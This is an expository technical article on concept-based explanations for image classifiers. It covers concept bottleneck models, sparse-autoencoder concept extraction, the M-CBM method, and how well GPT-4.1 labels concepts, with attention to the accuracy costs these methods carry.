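# Concept-based explanations for vision models and their effect on accuracy

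## Concept-based explanations and the accuracy they may cost

Concept-based explanations describe an image classifier's decisions in terms of properties that a person can name and recognise, such as "black mask across eyes" or "white wingbars". Some methods explain a finished classifier without changing how it works, while others rebuild the classifier so that it has to predict through the named concepts. Rebuilding gives a more direct explanation but often lowers accuracy, and much of the research since 2020 has tried to reduce that loss.

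### Classifiers and heat maps

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a bird species or a kind of skin lesion. Most of the computation happens in the backbone, a deep neural network that turns the picture into a vector of numbers called activations. A final layer computes a score for each class as a learned weighted sum of the activations, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the activations to produce correct labels, but nobody assigns them meanings, so people cannot interpret the computation. This is why such a classifier is called a black-box model.

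The usual explanation for a single prediction is a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the pixels with the most influence. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad among the classic methods for making one. The simplest method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and highlights the pixels where a small change would change the score a lot.

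If a heatmap highlights the head in a photograph of a bird, the classifier may have responded to a black mask, the shape of the beak, or a texture that birders have no word for. The map could look the same in each case. *CRAFT* (2022), which introduced a method for extracting concepts, says that such maps show "where" a model looks but not "what" it sees there. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that some heatmap methods produce similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights.

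People also misread the maps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions that differed in how often the caption matched the object. They then ran the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each one relied on the object or the words. Fifty people looked at heat maps from two of the networks and rated how much the object and the caption had mattered. They got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The dataset was artificial and the test covered only two kinds of map, but the question was about as easy as such questions get.

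Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which lets the user pick the concept. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary points in the direction of "more stripes". If $h_k$ is the score for class $k$ as a function of the activations, then $\nabla h_k \cdot v$ measures how the score changes as the activations move slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this value is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so the user repeats the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures and keeps only concepts whose scores differ reliably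 from 0.5. On two widely used networks, the method linked "striped" to zebras and "red" to fire engines, and found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron".

TCAV does not reduce the classifier's accuracy, because it leaves the classifier unchanged. For the same reason, it does not guarantee that the user has thought of the concepts that matter most.

### The concept bottleneck model

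A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes the concepts part of the computation. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) took up and named an idea that researchers had tried a decade earlier in face and animal recognition. The model has the form $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the image $x$ into one score for each named concept and $f$ predicts the class $\hat{y}$ from those scores alone. In an example from MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, a model scores "yellow legs" and "blue wings" before it predicts a barn swallow. For a skin image, the concepts might be "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation", and the class might be melanoma. The function $f$ is often a single linear layer, so a reader can multiply each score by its weight to see how much each concept added to the prediction. A person can also overwrite a score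 they disagree with and have the model predict again.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training their models on images $x$ labeled with both a class $y$ and concepts $c$. Here $L_Y$ is the penalty for a wrong class and $L_C$ is the penalty for wrong concept scores.

- Independent training fits $f$ and $g$ separately. It minimises $L_Y(f(c), y)$ for one and $L_C(g(x), c)$ for the other, so $f$ learns from the true concept labels.
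- Sequential training fits $g$ first, in the same way, and then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces, minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count against the class.

Joint training approaches ordinary training, which ignores the concepts, as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, and approaches the sequential model as $\lambda$ grows without limit. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), but $f$ then first receives imperfect concept scores at test time, which tends to lower accuracy. Sequential training removes this mismatch between training and test inputs.

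In grading knee arthritis from x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, all three CBMs had a slightly lower average error than the standard model (0.418 to 0.435, against 0.441, on a scale from 0 to 3). All three did worse than the standard model at telling 200 bird species apart. The standard model got 17.5% of test images wrong, the joint CBM 19.9%, the independent CBM 24.0% and the sequential CBM 24.3%. Koh and colleagues called the accuracies comparable on both tasks, but this understates the gap on birds. The joint model did best of the three on birds because it could adjust its concept scores to suit the species prediction, which also makes it less certain that each score still measures the concept it is named after.

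They also tested whether a model needs to be trained on the concepts. Linear classifiers, used much as in TCAV to find the bird concepts in the activations of an already trained standard model, got 9.3% of the concept labels wrong, against about 3% for the CBMs. For anyone who knows in advance which concepts matter, this is a reason to include them in training from the start.

### Where the concepts come from

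Defining the concepts in advance takes a lot of work, because someone has to choose them and then label thousands of images with them. Most later methods try to automate these steps, and those from 2022 to 2024 are now useful mainly as baselines.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) reused TCAV's concept vectors. They learned each one from 50 pairs of example images, which could come from a different dataset, and built the bottleneck on top of an already trained backbone. Where they had no examples, they took words from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge, and converted them into vectors with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) generated the list of concepts by prompting the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each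 class. Their method, LF-CBM, was the first CBM to scale to ImageNet, where it used 4,505 concepts.

Concept lists from language models include things that no photograph shows, such as "loud music". In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) therefore ran an object detector over the training images to look for each listed concept, and dropped the concepts it never found.

All of these methods start with a chosen set of concepts and rely on the backbone being able to recognise them. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reversed the order with DN-CBM, which extracts concepts from CLIP with a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active units) and then names them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model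 (M-CBM), which instead extracts concepts from the backbone of whatever classifier it converts. A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, then names the concepts and labels images with them.

De Santis and colleagues expect concepts that already exist in the backbone to be easier to learn and to predict the class better than concepts from a list. Their second motive is that when a model matches or exceeds human experts, its concepts may be worth learning from. They cite earlier work that extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

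Both families remain in use. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) divides current CBMs into supervised models, which train on human concept labels, and unsupervised models, which either take their concepts from large pretrained models or discover patterns and name them later.

### The three test datasets

De Santis and colleagues test M-CBM on three image datasets. The accuracies below are for the black-box models they converted. ResNet is a common family of backbones, and the number after the name is the number of layers.

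| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Backbone | Black-box accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 bird species | about 6,000 | about 5,800 | ResNet18 | 76.67% |
| ISIC2018 | 7 kinds of skin lesion | about 10,000 | about 1,500 | ResNet50 | 79.37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 general classes | about 1.3 million | 50,000 | ResNet50 | 76.15% |

The lesion classes in ISIC2018 differ greatly in size, so a model can reach high accuracy by favouring the common ones. De Santis and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. The black-box model's balanced accuracy is 75.37%.

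CUB is the standard testbed for CBMs because it comes with concept labels. One online worker per photograph marked which of 312 attributes the bird showed. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species, so if most crow photographs are marked as showing black wings, all of them get that label. They kept 112 attributes. The vote makes the labels consistent within a species but sometimes wrong about individual photographs, since a crow photographed from the front may show no wing. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-level labels agree with the original ones on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

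### Why a bottleneck may cost accuracy

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, define the accuracy gap as the difference between a CBM and an unconstrained linear classifier on the same backbone. Using the same backbone matters because a CBM can look better or worse depending on which black-box model it is compared with. For example, the standard bird model of Koh and colleagues, which uses a different backbone, reached 82.5% on CUB, nearly six points above the ResNet18 in the table.

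The gap may arise partly because the concepts do not contain enough information. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on only the per-image concept labels of CUB, without the photographs, and the best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time. Published accuracies for widely used CBMs exceed 70%. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the middle of a plausible range rather than a ceiling, because the labels contain mistakes and a model given the photograph can detect how curved a beak is, while the label records only yes or no. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that some CBMs get part of their accuracy from class information that the concept names do not express, a problem known as information leakage.

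The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues also lost accuracy when it had too few concepts. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 general visual concepts, but only to 60.0% with 527 concepts drawn from ConceptNet.

A concept can also be informative but hard for the backbone to detect, and detection errors then carry over to the class prediction. Explanations also have to be short enough to read, so the final layer can use only a few concepts per class. Oikarinen and colleagues measured the effect of this limit separately. On ImageNet, the standard model scored 76.13%. Limiting its final layer to 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, without using named concepts, lowered that to 74.35%, and LF-CBM with a similarly sparse final layer reached 71.95%. Somewhat under half of the loss therefore came from the sparse final layer alone.

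None of this makes a loss inevitable, as the knee x-rays show. Koh and colleagues worked out a simple case in which everything is linear and training data are plentiful. With $k$ concepts, $d$ input dimensions, and noise variances $\sigma_C^2$ for the concepts and $\sigma_Y^2$ for the target, they compared the avoidable error of an independently trained CBM with that of a standard model:

$$\frac{\text{CBM error}}{\text{standard error}} \le 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}$$

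The ratio is small when the concepts are few compared with the input dimensions and less noisy than the target. Arthritis grading plausibly comes closer to this than bird identification, since radiologists use those concepts to assign the grade. A bottleneck can also help when test images differ from training images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint CBM 48.2%.

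### Two meanings of "no trade-off"

When a paper reports that its CBM improves both accuracy and explanations, the comparison may be with earlier CBMs or with the original black-box model. A CBM can beat earlier CBMs on both counts and still be clearly less accurate than the black-box model.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made the stronger claim that they could convert any network into a post-hoc CBM "without sacrificing model performance". The plain version comes close to the original network on some tasks. With only eight concepts, it scored 0.947 on one set of skin lesions, against 0.963 for the original (the maximum is 1). On a second set the score fell from 0.821 to 0.736, which they nevertheless describe as a match, and on CIFAR-100 the loss was 18 points. A hybrid version recovers most of these losses by adding the raw activations to the class score alongside the concepts, so part of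 each prediction bypasses the named concepts.

Srivastava and colleagues report that VLG-CBM is at least 4.27 points more accurate than earlier CBMs when their explanations are equally brief. At equal brevity, M-CBM is also more accurate than the three older methods it was tested against, but it is less accurate than the black-box model on all three datasets. De Santis told MIT News that "black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours."

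Higher accuracy alone does not show that a CBM is better than earlier ones. *Clarity* (2026) compared several CBM designs and found that high accuracy often came with a loss of concept precision. Alshami and colleagues found supervised CBMs that predicted both classes and concepts well but relied on the wrong parts of the image.

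## Extracting the concepts a vision model has learned

M-CBM starts by searching the activations of a trained backbone for concepts. Each number in the activation vector is called a neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the simplest approach, treating each neuron as one concept, usually fails.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. For example, a neuron might be strongly active for both striped wings and wooden fences, so a high activation could mean that either one is in the picture. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each concept has a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

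Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three concepts: "red" as (1, 0), "striped" as (0, 1) and "feathered" as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for both red and feathered things, so its value alone is ambiguous. The two values together identify the concept if only one of the three is present, but an object that is both red and striped gives (1, 1), which looks the same as something very feathered. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts occur in the same image. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so they have room for a great many directions that barely overlap.

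A single direction cannot describe concepts that span several dimensions or interact with each other. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) cites work on such concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the concept directions from the activations alone, without labels or names. It has an encoder, which turns the activations $a$ into a vector of hidden units $h$, and a decoder, which turns the hidden units back into an approximation $\hat{a}$ of the activations. De Santis and colleagues use this standard form:

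$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_E^\top (a - b_D) + b_E\right), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b_D$$

$W_E$ and $W_D$ are learned weights, $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_D$ is the direction that one hidden unit represents. The reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its unit's activity, plus $b_D$.

Training minimises the average of the following loss over all training images:

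$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the hidden units' values multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. This penalty pushes the SAE to use few units at a time.

The penalty separates the concepts. In the two-neuron example, an SAE with one hidden unit per concept could perfectly reconstruct the activations (0.7, 0.7) as either 1.0 of "feathered" or 0.7 of "red" plus 0.7 of "striped". The hidden units add up to 1.0 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so using the single concept gives the lower loss.

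A second example shows how the two terms trade off. The activations are (3, 0.2), both weight matrices are the identity, $b_D = 0$, and each unit has an encoder bias of −0.5. The encoder computes (2.5, −0.3), which ReLU turns into hidden units of (2.5, 0). The decoder returns the same two numbers, so the squared error is $0.5^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.29$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.25 and the total loss is 0.54.

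Without the encoder bias, the reconstruction would be perfect and the loss would be only $0.1 \times 3.2 = 0.32$, so training at this penalty weight would keep the second unit active. At $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lower with the bias (2.79) than without it (3.2). A heavier penalty makes the units sparser but the reconstruction worse, and it tends to shrink large values as well as remove small ones.

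### M-CBM's autoencoders

De Santis and colleagues trained one SAE per dataset, with an expansion factor (the number of hidden units divided by the number of activations) of 4 or below. Earlier work on language models used factors of up to 256, but they kept theirs small because each additional concept adds to the cost of labelling images.

| Dataset | Activations | Hidden units (expansion) | Average active units per image | Recovered loss after pruning | Recovered accuracy after pruning |
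|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 512 | 512 (1×) | 7.66 | 89.40% | 98.41% |
| ISIC2018 | 2,048 | 512 (0.25×) | 17.14 | 99.41% | 96.84% (balanced) |
| ImageNet | 2,048 | 8,192 (4×) | 39.23 | 97.63% | 96.60% |

Only the ImageNet SAE has more hidden units than the layer has neurons. The other two can still find directions that are more meaningful than individual neurons, but if the layer is in superposition, meaning it encodes more concepts than it has neurons, they cannot represent all of those concepts.

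Training leaves many units that are never active or are active for very few images. To remove them, De Santis and colleagues counted the training images that activated each unit and dropped every unit below a cut-off. They chose the cut-off so that the recovered loss would fall by no more than about 1%. The recovered loss measures how well the black-box model still classifies when its final layer receives the reconstruction instead of the real activations:

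$$1 - \frac{L(\hat{a}) - L(a)}{L(0) - L(a)}$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The measure is 100% if the reconstruction gives the same loss as the real activations, and 0% if it gives the same loss as a vector of zeros.

Recovered accuracy is also measured relative to the black-box model, so the 98.41% on CUB means that the reconstruction preserved nearly all of that model's 76.67% accuracy. The lower recovered loss on CUB suggests that the reconstruction changed the predicted probabilities more than it changed which species ranked first.

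Pruning had almost no effect on these averages. Recovered accuracy before pruning was 98.39% on CUB and 96.68% on ImageNet. However, the loss of a rare concept may not show up in an average. For example, a sign that appears in only a few lesions could fall below the cut-off even if it matters a great deal for those lesions.

No single configuration worked for all three datasets, so De Santis and colleagues adjusted the settings for each. They tracked the reconstruction error, the number of active units, and the recovered loss and accuracy. They also plotted how often each unit was active, looking for one cluster of units that were almost never active and another of units that were active often enough to be concepts. They then picked random units from the second cluster and looked at the images that activated them most. When the other measures were good, most units seemed interpretable, but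 De Santis and colleagues say that this "cannot be guaranteed" and list the need for such supervision among M-CBM's limitations.

### Using the units directly

DN-CBM, the earlier method of Rao and colleagues, uses the hidden layer of the SAE as the concept bottleneck. They trained the SAE on the output of CLIP's image encoder for CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images. They named each hidden unit after the English word whose CLIP text vector is closest to the unit's decoder direction. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the class from the hidden units. Because the SAE does not depend on the task, Rao and colleagues could reuse it for ImageNet, a dataset of places and two sets of small images, training only a new linear classifier for each.

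In this design the concept score is the unit's activity, so the class prediction uses whatever the SAE found, but the unit's name may not describe it. Rao and colleagues showed people the images that activated a unit most, and asked whether the images had something in common and whether the name fitted. The SAE's units scored higher on both questions than CLIP's own neurons. Units whose directions were far from any word in the vocabulary scored poorly, which suggests that some of them do not represent a consistent concept.

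De Santis and colleagues treat a unit's name as a hypothesis about what the unit responds to, and such hypotheses are hard to check. They therefore use the SAE only to find candidate concepts and to select images for the multimodal language model to label. A separate concept bottleneck layer then learns to predict those labels from the backbone's activations. If a unit responds to both white wingbars and bright skies, training on the "white wingbars" labels should make the new layer ignore the skies.

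The new layer may, however, lose information that the unit carried. If the bright skies helped to predict the species, a layer that has learned only the wingbars will predict it less well. The recovered accuracies in the table are therefore not those of the finished M-CBM.

A separate layer also frees the method from CLIP, whose common space for images and text DN-CBM needs for its naming step.

### Whether the units match human concepts

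Both methods assume that most SAE units correspond to something a person could name. Good reconstruction does not prove this, because a unit can help rebuild the activations, or even predict the class, without meaning anything to a person. Several studies have tested the assumption on vision models.

One of them, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, is by Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 65,536 units on CLIP's activations for ImageNet pictures and gave each unit two scores:

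- **Interpretability.** CLIP-Dissect, an automatic naming tool, compares the unit's activity across many images with CLIP's own scores for 1,197 listed concepts. The unit takes the name of the best match, and the closeness of the match is its score.
- **Steerability.** LLaVA, a multimodal language model that uses the same image encoder, receives a blank white image and describes it in one word while the unit is set to a high value. The score is the similarity between that word and the unit's name.

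Setting the unit named "dishwasher" to a high value made LLaVA output "dishwasher", but doing the same with the unit named "rubble" made it output "shadow". Only 18.84% of the units were above average on both scores, and 36.26% were below average on both. In a repeat with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, 19.82% of the units were above average on both.

The dividing line is the average, so many units would fall below it even if all of them were good, and these shares do not show that four fifths of the units are useless. About 49% of the units with above-average interpretability were also above average in steerability, compared with 41% of the rest, so a unit that is easy to name is only slightly more likely to control the output. The interpretability scores matter more for M-CBM because it does not steer with its SAE units.

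Kulkarni and colleagues also checked how many concepts from existing lists the SAE contained, counting a concept as present if CLIP-Dissect labeled at least one unit with it. The SAE covered 96.3% of the 1,197 concepts used for the first test, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of the concepts on two larger lists related to ImageNet, despite having been trained on ImageNet pictures. True coverage may be higher, because each unit receives only one name, and when two listed concepts mean nearly the same thing, one of them can easily count as missing. The result also depends on how reliable CLIP-Dissect is, as they acknowledge.

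A user who needs a particular concept, such as a sign that dermatologists look for, cannot count on the SAE to find it. A missing concept is not always a fault in M-CBM, though, because the method is meant to find what the classifier uses rather than to cover a list.

Kulkarni and colleagues' remedy, CB-SAE, keeps the 30,000 units with the best combined scores and adds new units for concepts that the user requests and the retained units lack. The new units are trained to match CLIP's scores for those concepts and to restore the reconstruction quality lost in pruning. On one version of LLaVA, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and average steerability from 0.198 to 0.261, both on scales from 0 to 1. Almost all of this gain came from discarding weak units, since the retained units alone averaged 0.238 and 0.263. The new units therefore mainly benefit users by letting them specify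 concepts. The experiments covered steering text and image generators, so they do not show whether CB-SAE would make a more accurate classifier.

Researchers can also use human labels to check extracted concepts without relying on an automatic naming tool. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE units from CLIP and DINOv2 with attributes that people had marked in images. One attribute may correspond to several units. "Striped belly", for example, might split into a unit for stripes and a unit for bellies, so their method builds a small group of units for each attribute. It first picks the unit whose on-off pattern best fits the labels, sets aside the images that this unit accounts for, and picks the next unit to fit the remaining images. It stops when adding another unit no longer improves the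 overall match.

A good match could still come from something that accompanies the attribute, such as a typical background. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of synthetic images that differed in only one attribute and checked whether the matching units switched on or off as expected. SAEs with more units matched the labels better but often responded less reliably to the changed attribute, and medium-sized SAEs gave the best balance. M-CBM's limit of 4× was meant to save money, but this finding suggests a much larger SAE would not necessarily have given better concepts.

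Chiaburu and colleagues tested three kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on three vision models and found that good reconstruction was a poor guide to interpretability. To measure interpretability, they had a language model read captions of image patches along with a unit's activity on them, write a description of the unit, and use the description to predict the unit's activity on other images. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The SAEs explained 89 to 99% of the variation in the activations, but their average scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with each other.

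Low scores may partly result from the captions, which leave out visual detail. Human judgements also provide only limited support for the score. In a survey of 16 people covering two units, scores based on the language model's predictions correlated at 0.62 with scores based on people's predictions (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

### When a hidden concept conflicts with the known ones

An SAE direction that fits no human concept may be noise, or the list of human concepts may be incomplete. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect such gaps. Their example is a person who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. Digging down reduces both distances at once, which the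 person can't make sense of without adding the concept of depth.

Formally, let $Z_{rl}$ be the similarity between two known concepts $r$ and $l$, and let $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ be their similarities to an SAE direction $j$. The three are frustrated if

$$\mathrm{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \mathrm{sign}(S_{rj} S_{lj})$$

In the example, both distances have a negative relation to depth. On the surface, one distance increases as the other decreases, even though the product of the two relations is positive, which would suggest that the distances rise and fall together.

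An ordinary similarity measure treats all activations alike when comparing directions, including those with no bearing on the class. Parisini and colleagues instead give more weight to directions that strongly affect a black-box classifier's prediction when the classifier is unsure. In their simulations, this measure detected frustration that the ordinary one missed.

In the simulations, which used 600 artificial datasets, CBMs given only some of the concepts were less accurate when a hidden concept conflicted with the given ones than when it reinforced them or was independent of them. Under this frustration, the CBMs also predicted the given concepts themselves less accurately. The black-box model was about as accurate with a conflicting concept as with a reinforcing one. An incomplete concept list can therefore leave out useful information and also make the scores for the listed concepts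 worse.

The evidence from real images is thin. Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs on CLIP activations to tell gulls from terns in CUB, first with the concepts "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape" and then with "solid wing pattern" added. Adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two ($p = 0.0488$). This p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from ten cross-validation runs that shared much of their training data, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The labels for the three concepts also already showed the conflict. A parallel test with a language model on sarcastic headlines gave the same p-value. Neither test shows that the method can find a missing concept that nobody has thought of.

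### Plausible features from untrained networks

An SAE may also find features that look meaningful in a network that has learned nothing. In that case, interpretable features would not be evidence of what training taught the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon and a standard analysis found brain activity related to emotions. The paper lists SAEs among the methods that can produce convincing explanations of a randomised network, and argues that researchers should run every interpretability method on a randomised network as well as the trained one.

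Some evidence on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes from language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each SAE unit and then used the description to recognise the text that activated it. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

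Features from the random copies tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, however deep in the network they were. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already consists of sparse, recognisable parts and that even a random network preserves much of this structure. If so, the SAE may describe the input correctly but reveal little about what the model learned.

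A related objection concerns the SAE's training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a simulation with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. These SAEs had 32 times as many units as activations, far more than M-CBM's, so the percentages may not carry over.

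In the closest result for vision, Klotz and colleagues found that most existing measures did not reliably distinguish a trained SAE from one with random weights, while their own measures, based on human labels and altered images, did. But they applied both SAEs to a trained vision model, so they did not test whether an untrained vision model also yields plausible concepts.

This objection only partly applies to M-CBM. An untrained classifier has no useful accuracy to recover, so the high recovered accuracies show that the SAE's units preserve information that the trained classifier uses. But some units may represent simple colours and textures that the classifier did not learn, since these may pass through a random network much as single words do. Comparing M-CBM's concepts with those extracted in the same way from a ResNet with random weights would help to identify which ones the classifier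 learned.

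## Naming the concepts and labelling images with a language model

The SAE's units have directions in activation space but no names. M-CBM uses GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model that OpenAI released in 2025, to name the units and label images.

### From a unit to a name

Suppose one unit is most active for birds with a dark stripe through the eye. GPT-4.1 receives 10 images that strongly activate this unit, each with the relevant region highlighted. To find that region, De Santis and colleagues use the backbone's activations from the stage where they are still separate for each part of the image. They weight these activations by the unit's decoder direction, set negative values to zero and overlay the result on the image. For this unit, the highlight should fall around the eye.

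GPT-4.1 also receives 10 images that do not activate the unit. Five are random, and the other five are the ones most similar to the activating images. If all 10 were random, they might show mostly ducks and hummingbirds, and "small grey songbird" would separate the two sets just as well as "black mask across eyes". Including similar images, such as grey songbirds without a mask, rules out "small grey songbird".

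The prompt instructs GPT-4.1 to write a short description without class names. If the model uses one anyway, it has to try again. Without this rule, GPT-4.1 might name a unit "shrike", and the explanation for a shrike would be circular. The rule still allows names that nearly identify a class. In one ImageNet example, the concept that contributed most to the prediction "bridegroom" was "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet".

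M-CBM's names can be more specific than those of DN-CBM, which picks single words from a fixed vocabulary. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, M-CBM's top concept was "black mask across eyes", while DN-CBM's top two were "colors" and "kramer". The naming method is probably not the only reason for this difference, since DN-CBM's SAE was trained on general web images rather than bird images.

Highlighting can also mislead GPT-4.1. On ISIC2018, some minor concepts for ordinary moles refer to skin tone, which is hard to explain medically. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around a mole slightly changed how it looked, and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change.

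*Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a similar method but adds a filter after naming. A language model scores each name, and the method drops concepts that are not visible, do not help distinguish classes, or describe shortcuts such as the background. M-CBM has no such filter. Removing background concepts makes explanations more sensible, but if the original classifier relied on the background, a user would probably want to know.

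### Merging duplicate names

Two units often get almost the same name. To find duplicates, De Santis and colleagues put each name into a sentence such as "This is a visual concept in the context of bird species: black mask across eyes", with the subject area adjusted to the dataset. An OpenAI embedding model turns each sentence into a vector. If two vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction, the researchers put the two units' activations on a common scale and treat the units as one concept from then on.

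The threshold is strict, so names that overlap in meaning can stay separate. The finished bird model has both "gray body with white underparts" and "light gray body, black wings". After merging, 278 concepts remained for CUB, 73 for ISIC2018 and 2,648 for ImageNet.

### Labelling the images afresh

The name is only a hypothesis, because GPT-4.1 was given just ten images that strongly activate the unit. The unit may also respond to dark patches elsewhere on the head, or to something unrelated in images that activate it less strongly.

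GPT-4.1 labels images according to the name, and the concept bottleneck layer learns from these labels instead of copying the unit. A name that describes the unit badly may reduce accuracy, but it does not make the explanation false if the labels are correct.

Labelling every image for every concept would be too expensive, so M-CBM selects up to about 1,000 images per concept:

- **Active images.** M-CBM takes up to 500 images from the strongest 5% of those that activate the unit. If the strongest 5% contains fewer than 500 images, it takes the 500 strongest overall. If fewer than 500 images activate the unit at all, it takes all of them, rounded down to a multiple of 25.
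- **Inactive images.** It adds an equal number of images that do not activate the unit, half of them random and half similar to the active ones.

Both sets are balanced across classes as far as possible. If nearly all the images with a black mask showed shrikes, the layer could learn to recognise shrikes instead of masks. This problem is worse in VLG-CBM because it labels a concept only on images of classes already linked to that concept.

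GPT-4.1 then receives the images in 5 × 5 grids that mix active and inactive ones. With each grid, it also receives a second grid of the 25 images that activate the unit most, as a visual reference for the concept's name. It labels each image in the first grid "present" or "absent". Training ignores all other image-concept pairs, because treating them as "absent" would train the layer to predict "no mask" for thousands of masked birds.

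The number of labels varies a lot between datasets. On ImageNet, an average image activates about 39 units, so the average concept is active in roughly 19,000 of the 1.3 million training images. Its 500 active examples come from the fewer than 1,000 images with the strongest activations, so the labels provide little information about weaker activations. On CUB, the same calculation gives at most about 165 active training images per concept, so the average bird concept has at most about 330 training labels, well short of 1,000.

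### How accurate the labels are

De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with the human labels in CUB. They used 293 of the 312 original attributes, leaving out those with fewer than 50 positive examples. GPT-4.1 labelled 25 images for each attribute, or 7,325 in total. The reference images showed the attribute according to the human labels, so the test covers labelling but not the extraction or naming of concepts.

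| How GPT-4.1 labelled the images | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| 25 at a time, name only | 65.91% |
| 25 at a time, with reference images | 69.46% |
| One at a time, with reference images | 74.00% |

Reference images probably help most when a name is relative or vague. De Santis and colleagues give the examples "long tail" and "small nevus", which don't specify a length or size. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* that vague names also cause errors with everyday objects. The multimodal model Qwen3-VL labelled people, cars and guitars well but did badly on "mask", "tape" and "marker", and it often reported objects that were not there when a name was ambiguous or too broad. They addressed this by rewriting the question, for example to state what kind of thing the object is and which similar things do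 not count.

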